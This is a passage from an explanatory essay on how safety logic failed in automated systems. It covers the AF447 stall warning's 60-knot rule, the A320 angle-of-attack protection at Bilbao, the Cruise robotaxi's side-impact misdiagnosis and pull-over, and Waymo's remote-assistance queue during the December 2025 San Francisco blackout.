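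The later silences came from a different rule: if all three measured speeds are below 60 knots, the system treats all three angle-of-attack readings as invalid, and the warning cannot sound. The rule exists because the angle sensors need enough airflow to give a meaningful reading, and warnings based on them at very low airspeeds, such as during taxiing, would often be false. BEA's *Accident to the Airbus A330-203 flight AF 447 on 1st June 2009* (2011) adds that the speed readings become invalid only below 30 knots. Between 30 and 60 knots, the aircraft can therefore display a speed while the system treats the angle-of-attack readings as invalid.

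The rule treats a low measured speed as evidence of weak airflow. This inference fails in a deep stall, probably because the probes point forwards while the air arrives from well below. The last recorded values were a ground speed of 107 knots and a descent rate of 10,912 feet per minute (108 knots), so the aircraft was moving through the air at about 150 knots, ignoring wind. BEA's *Safety Investigation into the accident on 1 June 2009* (2011) reports that no valid angle of attack during the descent was below 35 degrees, so the stall warning should not have stopped at any point in those last minutes.

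Suppose the measured speed is 50 knots and the angle of attack is 42 degrees. The warning is silent because the angle reading is treated as invalid. If the pilot pushes the stick forward, which is the right response to a stall, the angle might fall to 38 degrees and the measured speed rise to 65 knots. The angle reading is then valid again and still far above the warning threshold, so the warning sounds. If the pilot pulls back, the measured speed drops and the warning stops. A pilot who judged each action by the warning would learn to do the opposite of what was needed.

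The BEA found that clear nose-down commands brought the stall warning back. It also found that on at least two occasions the pilot flying apparently reacted to the warning by pulling up, after which the warning stopped. The recordings cannot establish what he believed the warning meant.

The 60-knot rule checks whether a measurement is valid, but it had a validity envelope of its own because it did not distinguish an aircraft on the ground from one falling at a steep angle. The harm also depended on how the system handled invalid readings. It silenced the warning, and silence is also what the crew would hear in safe flight. A warning designed to continue until a valid reading fell below the threshold would have sounded until the impact, but it would have needed another way to prevent false alarms on the ground, such as a signal from the landing gear.

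### Crew, training, displays and warning logic

The stall warning had already sounded for 54 seconds when the 60-knot rule first silenced it, so the rule cannot explain how the stall began. The BEA considered it doubtless too late to recover by then. The rule matters more for the captain, who returned three seconds before the continuous warning stopped and then heard it start and stop as he tried to work out what had happened.

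The BEA studied 13 earlier losses of speed readings on A330s and the similar A340. All of them led to alternate law, the fallback control law, in 12 cases for the rest of the flight, and nine involved stall warnings. None of the crews appears to have applied the procedure for unreliable airspeed, yet all the aircraft stayed within their normal flight limits. Apart from some deliberate descents, their altitudes varied by about a thousand feet, so flight 447's sustained climb was unusual. The 13 were only the cases with enough data to study, but they show that crews could fly safely in alternate law without following the procedure.

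A 2003 flight by the Brazilian airline TAM came closer to the Air France 447 accident. After at least two probes had iced up, both pilots pulled back on their sticks, one of them all the way. The nose reached 13 degrees and the angle of attack 10 degrees. But when the stall warning sounded, the crew pushed the nose down hard, and the aircraft's height varied by less than 600 feet. The early mistake was similar, but the crew's response to the warning led to a different outcome.

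That comparison favours the crew's response as the explanation, but it does not explain why the response failed. BEA pointed to training. Neither copilot had practised manual flying or the unreliable-airspeed procedure at high altitude. Their simulator exercises on stalls took place at about 10,000 feet, where the margin before a stall is wider, and they knew the warning was coming. Crews in other incidents had also doubted stall warnings, so BEA thought many crews would have ignored the first short bursts, as this one did.

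The pilot flying may have believed that the aircraft was going too fast. He said he had the impression of speed, and he reduced thrust and tried to extend the speedbrakes. Pilots learned to associate shaking with excessive speed as well as with a stall, although on the A330 shaking occurs only near a stall. The noise of the air and a display suggesting acceleration may have reinforced this belief.

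The displays gave him little help. The computers had rejected the speed data, but the messages listed only the consequences, such as the loss of the autopilot, so the crew had to infer the cause. An altitude alert sounded for 34 of the 46 seconds between the autopilot's disconnection and the continuous stall warning. Nothing showed the angle of attack directly, and the stall speed marker had disappeared along with the other limits.

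Another display, the flight director, may have encouraged him to pull up. Its crossbars show the pilot where to point the nose. They disappear when the computers have fewer than two speed sources classified as valid, and return automatically once two have been valid again for about a second. At 2:10:26 they returned, indicating a climb of 6,000 feet per minute, roughly the aircraft's actual rate. From 2:10:47 to 2:11:40, during most of the continuous stall warning, they indicated a climb of 1,400 feet per minute. BEA thought the pilot had probably tried to follow them.

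Two blocked probes can give the same wrong speed. In two of the 13 earlier incidents, crews re-engaged the autopilot while two speeds matched but were wrong. On flight 447, the speeds behind the final instruction to climb were probably correct, but that did not make climbing sensible. The check tested whether the speed data were consistent, but a pilot could take the crossbars' return as a sign that their guidance was sound.

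In 2011, Air France and the pilots' union SNPL emphasized the equipment's role more than BEA did. According to FlightGlobal, an aviation news service, Air France complained to the European regulator about the "misleading stopping and starting" of the stall warning. SNPL argued that the warning had sounded in response to every correct action. BEA had withdrawn a recommendation on the warning as premature, and noted that flight tests never reach such extreme angles of attack. The union threatened to stop assisting the investigation until BEA could assure it that the crew were not becoming scapegoats. The union's claim about "every" correct action overstates the evidence, but the warning could behave as the union described, and BEA asked in its final report for a review of how it works at very low measured speeds.

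The final report lists a chain of events without ranking the factors behind it. BEA's broadest criticism was that the whole arrangement assumed a surprised crew would first control the aircraft, then identify the fault and find the right procedure. On flight 447, the crew lost control in the first minute, which also prevented them from diagnosing the fault. In Simplex terms, the pilots were part of the fallback, and the event that triggered it also made them less able to do their part.

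### What regulators changed

The probes had passed tests stricter than the law required. Airbus specified 26 icing conditions, ten to cover the regulations and 16 of its own. But BEA found that most of the reported losses of airspeed readings in cruise had occurred outside the official icing envelope, and no wind tunnel could reproduce everything an aircraft meets. Airbus had told the European regulator, EASA, of 17 temporary probe blockages between 2003 and 2008, nine of them in 2008. EASA left replacement of the probes voluntary, and Air France began replacing them two days before the accident.

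In 2009 EASA prohibited A330s and A340s from using the type of Pitot probe fitted to flight 447, and allowed its successor in only one of the three positions. With a different make in the other two, a single weakness was less likely to affect all three speed readings. EASA also strengthened the technical standard for Pitot probes that October. In March 2011 it proposed certification rules requiring probes to work in ice crystals and in mixtures of crystals and supercooled water. These rules were still proposals when BEA reported in July 2012, but EASA was already imposing similar requirements on new aircraft types through special conditions.

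A December 2010 directive covered cases where speed readings agree but are wrong. It required crews to wait until the speeds had been consistent with flight for 30 seconds before re-engaging the autopilot. EASA's test pilots tried multiple blockages in a simulator and confirmed the failure's existing severity classification of "major", which assumed that trained crews could manage it. BEA concluded that the accident did not support that assumption, and wanted more evidence from airline operations.

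### The protection that opposed the pilots at Bilbao

Normal law would have blocked the nose-up commands that stalled flight 447. But on 7 February 2001, the same kind of protection blocked nose-up commands that pilots needed as Iberia flight 1456, an Airbus A320 with 143 people on board, was landing at Bilbao. The aircraft was in normal law with no sensor fault, so the main law, rather than a fallback, failed at the edge of its envelope. CIAIAC's *Accident of aircraft Airbus A-320-214, registration EC-HKJ, at Bilbao Airport* (2006), the official Spanish investigation, explains how it happened.

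With the flaps fully out, the protection was meant to take over at an angle of attack of 12 degrees and never let it exceed 15. To act in time during violent manoeuvres, the software also looked ahead. It became active when

α + f × dα/dt > 12°,

where α is the angle of attack, dα/dt its rate of increase in degrees per second, and f a factor that depends on the stick. The factor was 0 when the stick was less than 5 degrees back, 1 when it was more than 10 degrees back, and rose steadily in between. Suppose the angle is 9 degrees and increasing by 4 degrees per second. With the stick 7 degrees back, f is 0.4 and the sum is 10.6, so the protection stays off. With the stick 10 degrees back, the sum is 13 and the protection takes over.

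The formula treats a rapidly rising angle of attack as the start of a dangerous manoeuvre. Near the runway at Bilbao, a downdraught made the aircraft sink, both pilots pulled back, and a strong updraught then increased the angle of attack. An A320 adds the movements of its two sticks, and the combined stick deflection soon passed 10 degrees. The protection activated although the real angle of attack never exceeded 10 degrees. The formula had no input that distinguished a gust from a manoeuvre.

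Once active, the protection used the stick position to set an angle of attack instead of an acceleration. It could also lower the nose further when the speed was falling, to damp a slow oscillation of speed and height. A change in the wind then reduced the airspeed, and the software may have responded as if this were such an oscillation. To switch the protection off, the pilots would have had to push the stick forward while sinking towards the runway. They kept pulling, but the elevators moved no more than 3 degrees. The aircraft landed slightly nose-down at 1,200 feet per minute, with a peak acceleration of 4.75g. The nose gear collapsed, one passenger was seriously injured and the aircraft was damaged beyond economic repair.

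Airbus tested the explanation in a simulator. Its engineers worked out the wind from the recorded flight, combined it with the pilots' stick movements and reproduced the landing. This match is weak evidence, because the wind came from the same recording. It is more informative that the simulation did not reproduce the aircraft's behaviour with older software, which lacked the look-ahead term. CIAIAC concluded that the protection had prevented the pilots from raising the nose, under a combination of gusts and simultaneous stick movements that the designers had not considered. It also noted that the steep approach and higher approach speed had added to the rate of descent, and that abandoning the landing earlier might have avoided the impact.

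Within weeks, Airbus told crews of the affected aircraft to use less flap and at least 10 knots of extra speed when landing in gusty conditions. Crews were also to abandon the landing immediately if an excessive-descent warning sounded below 200 feet. The lower flap setting raised the protection's threshold from 12 to 14.5 degrees. FlightGlobal reported that the permanent software change would be the second modification of this protection.

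The new software removed the look-ahead term. It also made the protection easier to leave below 200 feet, releasing it when the angle of attack is at least 2 degrees below the threshold and the stick is no more than 8 degrees back. The easier exit might not have helped at Bilbao, where the combined stick movement passed 10 degrees. Removing the look-ahead term probably would have helped, because the measured angle of attack stayed below the 12-degree threshold throughout.

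## The Cruise robotaxi that pulled over with a pedestrian underneath

At Bilbao, the flight software classified a gust as a dangerous manoeuvre and then responded as its designers had intended. A robotaxi in San Francisco failed in a similar way on 2 October 2023. It hit a pedestrian head-on, but its software classified the collision as a side impact and pulled the car over, as it was designed to do in that case. The car dragged the pedestrian, who was underneath it, about 20 feet.

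The car belonged to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, and had nobody on board. The engineering consultancy Exponent reconstructed the crash for the company. Cruise (2024) filed the analysis with the California Public Utilities Commission, along with a report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel on how the company had dealt with regulators.

At about 9:30 pm, the Cruise car and a Nissan with a human driver were waiting side by side at a red light. When it turned green, both drove towards a crosswalk on the far side of the junction, where a woman was crossing against a "Do Not Walk" signal. She crossed the Cruise car's lane and stopped in the Nissan's. The Nissan hit her, carried her on its bonnet and roof for 1.7 seconds and threw her in front of the Cruise car. The Nissan's driver fled.

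| Seconds from the Cruise car's impact | Event |
|---|---|
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits the woman at about 22 mph, without braking |
| −0.78 | She lands in the Cruise car's lane, 21.5 feet short of the point of impact |
| −0.25 | The software commands braking and steering, at 19.1 mph |
| 0 | The car hits her at 18.6 mph, and the software diagnoses a side impact |
| 0.23 | The left front wheel runs over her |
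| 1.78 | The car comes to a full stop |
| 1.83 | The car moves off again to pull over, reaching up to 7.7 mph |
| 3.8 | The traction control system registers wheel slip |
| 5.8 | The software enters a degraded mode and begins to stop the car |
| 8.8 | The car comes to rest |

In *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)*, the law professor Bryant Walker Smith points out that Exponent is known for working with defendants and that Cruise blacked out much of the analysis, even the number of cameras on the car. In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, Philip Koopman (2024) advises readers to assume that both reports put Cruise in the best possible light. He still uses Exponent's timings, but draws much harsher conclusions from them.

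### Learned prediction before the crash

Cruise's software used a neural network to predict how nearby road users would move. It had tracked the woman for more than half a minute before the crash and correctly predicted that she would be out of the car's lane by the time the car arrived. The car therefore accelerated from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph while she was still crossing in front of it. Koopman considers this inconsistent with a California rule that drivers approaching a pedestrian in a crosswalk must take due care and slow down. The rule also accepts other action that keeps the pedestrian safe, so the car may not have broken it.

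About 4.8 seconds before the impact, the predicted paths of the woman and the Nissan were consistent with a collision. But the planning software checked only whether either of them would enter the Cruise car's path, not whether they might hit each other. Exponent lists this omission as a contributing factor.

After the woman landed in the lane, the software could have avoided hitting her only if it had commanded the brakes at that instant. According to Exponent's timeline, it took about half a second to do so. A Cruise statement quoted in Route Fifty's *California suspends Cruise robotaxis, and questions mount* (2023) put the delay at 460 milliseconds, "faster than most human drivers". Exponent agrees that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her too. Drivers need 1.1 to 1.6 seconds to respond even to a hazard they expect, and at this speed they would need more than another second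 to stop.

Exponent also suggests that the collision might have been unavoidable even if the software had reacted when the Nissan hit the woman. That is hard to reconcile with its own calculation that the car could have stopped short of her if it had started braking 0.78 seconds before impact. The Nissan hit her more than two seconds before that point, which is a long time for software to react. Koopman adds that earlier braking might at least have made the impact less severe.

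These failures help to explain the first collision. They do not explain why a car that had already stopped moved off again.

### How the software chose between stopping and pulling over

Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* (2023) attributes that choice to the software's collision detection subsystem, which both detected collisions and selected the car's response. In many cases the car would pull over out of traffic, and in others it would stop and stay where it was. The response depended on what the car had hit, which part of the car was involved and how severe the collision seemed.

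According to Exponent, the subsystem registered a collision when data from several sources exceeded a threshold. It then sorted the other party into one of two classes: motor vehicles and other large objects, or pedestrians, cyclists and anything small or unidentified. It also assigned the impact to the front, rear, left or right of the car. It used this information to estimate how likely an injury was and to select a stopping manoeuvre. In this crash, it classified the impact as a side impact and selected an "outermost lane stop", in which the car moves to the edge of the road before parking. If it had classified the impact as frontal, it would have made an emergency stop.

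Pulling over is sensible after many collisions, because a car stopped in a traffic lane blocks the road and other vehicles may hit it. But the manoeuvre is safe only if the route to the roadside is clear and nobody is under the car, caught on it or lying against a wheel. Staying still requires fewer assumptions, since a stationary car cannot drag anyone.

The pull-over manoeuvre depended on an unstated condition, that nobody was under the car. The subsystem could check this only indirectly, from the side of the car on which it had placed the impact. The day after the crash, Cruise's safety and engineering teams asked whether to ground the fleet until they could make the cars better at detecting people underneath. Chief executive Kyle Vogt and the chief operating officer decided against it.

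### Why the software diagnosed a side impact

The subsystem located an impact using the last positions the tracking software had recorded for nearby objects. Tracking of the woman had become intermittent within a second of the Nissan hitting her. By the time the Cruise car reached her, she was lying face down so close to its front that its lidar, a laser distance sensor, could detect little of her. Only one raised leg, bent outwards towards the next lane, was still in view. Her tracked position therefore differed from her real one, and the subsystem placed the impact on the car's side.

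The software last recognised the pedestrian as a person 0.3 seconds before impact, and the car braked for an unidentified object in the road ahead. Exponent rules out the lost classification as a cause of the second movement, because the subsystem treated unidentified objects in the same way as pedestrians. Cruise's rules therefore allowed a car to drive off, with no human decision, after hitting what it had to presume was a person, as long as the impact seemed to be on the side. Koopman criticises that rule as well as the diagnosis, because even after a real side impact the person may not have fallen clear of the rear wheels.

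The pullover depended on a second error, this one in the software's map. The car had stopped in the lane nearest the edge of the road, which is where an outermost lane stop is supposed to end. But the map mislabelled the edge of that lane, so the software did not accept the position and moved the car on. With a correct map, the car would probably have stayed where it was despite the wrong diagnosis. Exponent treats the diagnosis as the root cause and the map as a contributing factor. Koopman replies that map errors are inevitable and that such a system has to tolerate them.

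Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed to the crash. The error was in the software's assumptions about the world, as it is when a formula for safe following distance is applied on ice.

The car also had evidence that could have corrected the diagnosis before it moved again. It had tracked a pedestrian until another vehicle hit her a few feet away, then lost her, and then registered a collision of its own. Its anti-lock brakes had activated as the wheel ran over her. A wide-angle camera on the left side captured her feet and lower legs from the impact until the car came to rest. The software briefly detected the legs but did not classify or track them. Exponent compares the car with a human driver to excuse the first collision, but does not excuse the second movement. It writes that an attentive driver would have known that something had happened and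 would not have driven on without investigating.

### The check on wheel rotation

The dragging ended because Cruise's software continuously checked for malfunctions in the car, a check unrelated to pedestrians. The software ranked malfunctions in five degraded states. In the mildest, the car could keep working until the end of its shift. In the third it pulled over, in the fourth it slowed gradually while steering away from places such as junctions, and in the fifth it stopped quickly in its lane.

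As the car pulled forward, the woman's body resisted its movement, and at 3.8 seconds a wheel slipped. The left rear wheel's rotation increasingly differed from that of the other three. At 5.8 seconds the accumulated difference triggered a degraded state that made the car stop, but the software still had not recognised that anyone was underneath.

This check was cruder than the collision diagnosis. It compared the rotation of the four wheels without using lidar, a map or tracked objects, so the errors that had caused the wrong diagnosis could not affect it. The stall warning on Air France 447 was not independent in this way, because it relied on incorrect speed readings.

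The check was also slow. The software entered the degraded state two seconds after the first wheel slip, and the car took another three seconds to stop. Exponent calls the response an immediate stop, but Koopman matches it to the state in which the car slows gradually. The timing supports Koopman. The car had braked at an average of 0.44g in its first stop, and at that rate it could have stopped from 7.7 mph in about 0.8 seconds.

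Without the check, the outcome could have been much worse, because Cruise's cars could continue for up to 100 feet or a full block to find a place to pull over. The Quinn Emanuel report includes accounts of an internal meeting at which Vogt said it was good that the car had stopped after 20 feet.

### Remote staff connected too late

Cruise's remote assistance contractors in Arizona could also have recognised the danger, since they connected to the car's video and sound within about five seconds of the impact. One later said they had seen the woman flung onto the bonnet and that "you could see and hear the bumps". Another said the car "was already pulling over to the side". But Cruise told regulators that the remote staff gave the car no input until after its final stop. The contractors' remarks come from a Cruise employee's interview notes, and Quinn Emanuel could not interview either contractor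 to confirm them.

A faster connection would hardly have helped, because remote staff can act as a safeguard only if the car stays stopped until they can respond. This car stopped for a twentieth of a second and moved again 1.83 seconds after the impact. Exponent estimates that a driver takes 2 to 3 seconds to respond to an unexpected hazard at night, so someone watching live from the moment of impact would probably still have been working out what had happened when the car moved off.

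Koopman therefore recommends that a car wait briefly for remote assistance after a collision, and argues that it should not move until it has located everyone nearby, including anyone who may be underneath. Koopman also thinks Cruise removed human safety drivers too early, since a person on board could have prevented the dragging.

A car that waits for help can block traffic. Cruise had already faced public criticism when its stranded cars did so, and Koopman suspects that this criticism influenced the design. But one car waiting after a collision would have caused little disruption, because the staff connected within seconds. Waiting is a weaker safeguard when many cars need help at once, as Waymo's fleet did in a San Francisco blackout.

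### Koopman's objection to the minimal risk condition

Cruise defended the second movement in a statement that Route Fifty quoted, saying that its cars were designed to reduce safety risks after a collision as far as the driving context allowed, and that "this is called achieving a minimal risk condition".

Koopman objects that the name implies more than the definition requires. The engineering standard that defines the term describes it only as a stable stop meant to reduce the risk of a crash, and explicitly does not set safety requirements. A car parked at the roadside with someone under its wheels could satisfy the definition, because it is stopped, stable and out of traffic.

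California's definition has a related gap. It describes a low-risk condition that a vehicle resorts to when its driving system fails or when a human driver does not respond to a request to take over. Both triggers concern a vehicle that can no longer drive itself properly, but the Cruise car could still drive and had just hit someone. Moving a faulty car out of traffic protects its passengers and other drivers from a collision. After a car hits a pedestrian, the pedestrian may be the person most at risk, and moving the car can injure them further.

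The term also obscured what had happened. In a meeting on 16 October, Cruise told the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) that the collision had triggered one minimal risk condition, which pulls the car to the side of the road, and that another had brought it to its final position. Cruise used the same term for the manoeuvre that dragged the woman and the stop that ended it. Two Cruise employees recalled that one of them had mentioned a minimal risk condition to the DMV the day after the crash. Quinn Emanuel concluded that even if this was so, regulators would not have learned from the phrase that anyone had been trapped under a moving car.

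Koopman's argument shows that engineers cannot call a manoeuvre low-risk without specifying whose risk they mean and what must be true around the car when the manoeuvre starts. It does not show that cars should never pull over after a collision, and Koopman accepts that leaving a traffic lane quickly is desirable.

### An "edge case"

Some at Cruise thought nobody could reasonably have designed for this crash. Vogt called it an extremely rare "edge case". After regulators asked whether the car should have anticipated it, other staff used the words "unrealistic" and "insane hypothetical". In notes for a meeting with the federal National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), staff argued that no one could expect a neighbouring car to hit a pedestrian and throw her over itself into the next lane.

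They had a point about that sequence of events, but the pull-over manoeuvre failed because the pedestrian was low on the ground in front of the car when it hit her, not because of the Nissan. A person can end up in that position by tripping, collapsing or falling off a bicycle. Cruise described the defect in these broader terms in its recall report, as one that could occur after a collision with a pedestrian "positioned low on the ground".

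Vogt also judged rarity by the wrong measure. A crash like this was certainly rare per mile, since Cruise's fleet had driven more than five million miles, but the manoeuvre was for use after collisions, so the relevant measure was how often a collision left someone under the car. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025), which closed the agency's investigation, counts five collisions between Cruise vehicles and pedestrians, three of which caused injury. In at least one of the five, the car then dragged the person it had hit. Five cases are far too few to estimate a rate, but they don't support the idea that the manoeuvre's designers could ignore people under the car.

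Koopman objects more generally that developers' impressions of what is realistic should not override methodical safety engineering. Smith warns against the opposite simplification of reducing the incident to "a driverless car dragged a pedestrian," which leaves out the driver who hit the woman first and fled, and Cruise's failure to tell the public what its car had done.

### The suspension and the recall

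On 24 October 2023, the California DMV suspended Cruise's permit for driverless operation on two grounds (*Order of Suspension*, 2023). It considered the vehicles unsafe because pulling over with the woman underneath had increased the risk of further injury and may have caused it. It also concluded that Cruise had misrepresented safety information by not disclosing the second movement at the meeting on 3 October. Quinn Emanuel found that Cruise had probably played, or tried to play, the full video at that meeting, but that its staff never pointed out the dragging.

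Two days later Cruise paused driverless operations nationwide, and in November it recalled the software in all 950 of its driverless systems. Before deciding on the recall, it spent about three weeks searching past driving data and running simulations to find out whether the error could recur.

To remedy the problem, Cruise updated the collision detection subsystem. It stated that with the new version the car would have remained stationary on 2 October. It did not explain how in the recall report, so outsiders could not tell whether the subsystem now located impacts more accurately or Cruise had narrowed the conditions for pulling over. The difference matters for other crashes because a better estimate of the point of impact can still be wrong, whereas a rule that keeps the car still after any collision with a possible pedestrian would not depend on that estimate.

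The recall covered only the car's behaviour after a collision. NHTSA had opened its investigation into the wider question of whether Cruise vehicles were cautious enough around pedestrians in the road, including whether they accelerated towards people in crosswalks. The agency closed the case in January 2025, citing the recall and the fact that Cruise had ceased operations and no longer had any automated vehicles on public roads.

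## Waymo's fleet in the San Francisco blackout

After the Cruise crash, Koopman recommended that a robotaxi wait for remote staff before it moves again. On 20 December 2025, a power cut put out traffic lights in San Francisco, and Waymo's robotaxis waited for remote staff at the affected junctions. So many cars sent requests for help that the staff fell behind, and some of the waiting cars blocked buses, an ambulance and fire crews.

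A substation fire caused the power cut. According to Smart Cities Dive, the main outage began at 1:09 pm and peaked two hours later, when about 130,000 customers, nearly a third of the city, had no electricity.

When a traffic signal is dark, Waymo's cars fall back on a hand-written rule to treat it as a four-way stop, where each car halts and then crosses in order of arrival. Sometimes a car also asks a remote worker to confirm that it may go, and waits in place for an answer. Waymo reported in *Autonomously navigating the real world*, a blog post published three days after the outage, that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday.

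### The afternoon and evening of 20 December

At a hearing on 9 January, Waymo's lawyer told the California Public Utilities Commission that the number of stopped cars was confidential (*Prehearing Conference*, 2026). Three weeks later, Waymo (2026) published the number of stops in a filing with the commission. Between noon and 11 pm, 829 of its cars spent time in the blacked-out area. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more that met the commission's definition of needing outside help. In more than 96% of these stops, the car eventually drove on by itself; in the rest, people had to retrieve the car by hand. The figure of over 1,500 stalled robotaxis in a summary by SFCTA, the county transportation authority, actually counts stops, about two per car. Waymo cautions that some of the stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion.

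Waymo began returning cars to the depot at about 3 pm because some of its own facilities had lost power. By its account, the cars had no notable trouble with dark signals until about 5 pm, when they began sending far more requests for confirmation than usual. At about 5:55 pm, Waymo suspended its ride service and sped up its efforts to park cars or call them back.

The city's records show trouble earlier, at 2:20 pm, when the first fire crew to reach the burning substation had to move a Waymo car to make room for other crews. That case comes from *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which the agency filed for itself and the city's emergency services. The filing lists 42 incidents involving automated vehicles between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. The true number was probably higher, because emergency work took priority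 over writing reports.

A stalled Waymo car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. Another blocked a fire crew on its way to a fire off Grant Avenue, although the city had told operators at 5:32 and 5:37 pm to keep their cars out of the area. At 5:53 a dispatcher was still on hold with Waymo's hotline for emergency services. By then the mayor had texted Waymo's chief executive about the blocked fire crew, according to Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026). Dispatchers called the hotline 31 times that day, and one spent 53 minutes on a call, mostly on hold.

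### Taking turns at a dark junction

The four-way stop rule depends on drivers taking turns. When one car waits on each side of a small junction, the last to arrive waits for only three others. On a wide street with several full lanes on each side, drivers may disagree about whose turn it is. Those who edge forward get through, while a car driven cautiously can wait a long time for a gap. Pedestrians may cross in the gaps that do appear.

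Police officers can also replace turn-taking. According to Waymo's blog post, congestion during the blackout forced police to direct traffic by hand at some intersections. Even when a car's turn comes at one of these intersections, it must wait if an officer is holding its lane.

The rule depends only on who arrived first, but it has an unstated condition that other drivers are taking turns. The request for confirmation offers some protection because a person may notice when they aren't, but people make mistakes too. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report from Senator Edward J. Markey's office on seven companies' use of remote staff, describes a Waymo car that illegally passed a school bus after a remote worker gave it incorrect information.

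It is unclear how many of the stops on 20 December happened because drivers failed to take turns. Waymo mentions "erratic behavior by other drivers" as one possible cause but gives no breakdown. It puts more weight on slow replies from its remote staff.

### Requests that arrive together

Asking a person for confirmation works well if cars' requests arrive independently. Suppose, for illustration, that remote staff can answer 20 requests a minute and that 800 cars each ask for help once every 80 minutes on average. Staff then receive an average of ten requests a minute. If the requests are independent, more than 20 will arrive in only about one minute out of 600.

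Requests are not independent during a blackout, because it puts many cars in front of dark signals at once. Suppose 60 requests arrive each minute for ten minutes and staff answer 20 a minute. At the end of the surge, 400 of the 600 requests are still waiting. If arrivals then drop to 5 a minute, the queue shrinks by 15 a minute and takes about 27 minutes to clear. If staff answer requests in order, the last car to ask during the surge waits 20 minutes.

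The table shows the same calculation for surges of different sizes, each lasting ten minutes.

| Requests per minute in the surge | Waiting when it ends | Minutes to clear the queue | Longest wait (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 25 | 50 | 3 | 2.5 |
| 40 | 200 | 13 | 10 |
| 60 | 400 | 27 | 20 |

At 15 requests a minute no lasting queue forms, and the staff's response times would give no sign that a surge four times as large could leave cars stuck for 20 minutes. Waymo's lawyer told the January hearing that the confirmation check had worked in earlier, smaller outages. The table shows how that could be true yet provide little evidence of how the check would perform in a large one. The same pattern would also fit Waymo's account that the afternoon went well until the number of requests rose.

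A larger fleet increases the number of requests, as a larger outage does. If 200 cars in a blackout send 15 requests a minute, 800 cars behaving the same way send 60. Waymo introduced the check when it had fewer cars, and wrote after the blackout that it was refining the procedure "to match our current scale".

An engineer who tested one car at one dark junction would see it stop, ask for confirmation, get a prompt answer and drive on. A thousand repetitions would give the same result, because the wait depends on how many other cars are already in the queue, and there would be none. Finding the problem would require testing many cars at once or doing the arithmetic above, which needs only the peak rate of requests and the rate at which staff can answer them.

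Outsiders can't do that calculation for real fleets because all seven companies that Markey's office questioned refused to disclose how often their remote staff step in. However, Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) states that about 70 remote assistants are on duty worldwide at any time for 3,000 vehicles, or one for every 43. They answer requests and do not watch the cars continuously, so nobody is monitoring a car that has not requested help.

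The illustrative queue is also optimistic because it ignores the effect of waiting cars on the rest of the fleet. A car that waits in a traffic lane can block other robotaxis, which may then ask for help themselves. If these extra requests kept arrivals at 15 a minute after the surge instead of 5, the queue of 400 would take 80 minutes to clear. Answering requests in order can add to the delay, since a car near the front of the queue may be stuck behind one whose request is 300 places further back.

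SFCTA reports that Waymo also blamed the surge of requests from its cars for slow answers to dispatchers on the emergency hotline. Each car blocking a lane could therefore generate both its own request and a call from someone it was blocking, when staff were already behind.

### Waymo's changes and the criticism

Waymo called the blackout a "novel challenge", and at a city hearing in March it apologised for the disruption. It has made two main changes to how the fleet handles dark signals. A sudden rise in requests about them now triggers an internal alert so staff can respond sooner. Waymo can also mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars there more context and reduces the number of requests. *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) reports that Waymo's product director told the hearing that cars in such a region "don't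 even need to reach out" at dark lights.

Marking the region addresses the queue directly by reducing requests. In the example, a 70% cut would lower them from 60 a minute to 18, which the staff could handle. This also removes the human check in many cases, so more depends on whether drivers actually take turns. Waymo says in its filing that its cars recognise dark signals confidently in most contexts, but recognising a dark signal does not establish whether nearby drivers are following the four-way stop rule.

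Koopman told Fortune that the cars' software did not appear to have failed. He called the event an "operational management failure" because Waymo could not help so many cars at once. He thought Waymo should have suspended service as soon as the cars started having problems. At the March hearing, a Waymo manager said the company did not immediately cancel trips because its protocol was to get riders safely to their destinations, according to The Voice of San Francisco. Waymo found that the utility's estimates of when power would return had been too optimistic.

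The city's records support Koopman on the timing. Incident reports peaked between 6 and 8 pm, after Waymo had suspended the service. Suspension stops new trips, but cars already out still have to park or reach a depot, and many had to cross junctions where the traffic lights were out to do so. A fleet that withdraws only after clear signs of trouble may therefore have to do so when withdrawing is hardest.

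Koopman was more worried about an earthquake, in which thousands of stopped robotaxis could block the roads. He and another expert, Cummings, want additional permit requirements for companies whose fleets exceed a certain size, according to *Waymo's San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2025), a Reuters report. San Francisco's agencies have similarly asked regulators for emergency-plan requirements that become stricter as a fleet grows.

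In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, written before Waymo had published its figures, Bryant Walker Smith criticises how the system is organised. He speculates that companies may be bad at sorting and assigning requests when there are too many, and that this could cause longer delays than the shortage of staff alone. He also noticed robotaxis blocking one another in images of the blackout, and argues that clearing such a jam may require moving particular cars first. That is difficult if the system treats each car as independent. SFCTA reports that Waymo has since created a form of triage for operational problems, which might help with this, but gives no details of how it works.

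Smith also thinks the definition of the minimal risk condition is too weak, and that a car may not deserve its classification if it pauses in an active lane where a human would not. Waymo's cars are classed as level 4, meaning they can bring themselves to an acceptable stop without human help. Smith argues that if a car needs a person to get it out of a lane, it might be more accurate to class it as level 3, where the system can rely on a person to take over.

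Companies told Markey's office that a car that cannot reach its remote staff in time will often pull over. That would free the lane, but as the office's report observes, it assumes that the car can pull over without help. The state's newer rules make a similar assumption. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* explains that local emergency officials can now declare a temporary zone that automated vehicles must not enter and that those already inside must leave. This would help keep other cars away from a fire, but a car waiting for confirmation in a blocked street might be unable to leave.

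### The stranded cars of 4 July

On 4 July 2026, dozens of Waymo cars got stuck in the Presidio, a district beside the Golden Gate Bridge, as crowds left a fireworks display, and some had to be towed. Waymo attributed the problem to "extreme traffic congestion", according to ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026). Many people nearby reported losing mobile phone service. Koopman told the station that a car without communications cannot get help, and that a few dozen assistants could not free 100 cars at once even with a working connection.

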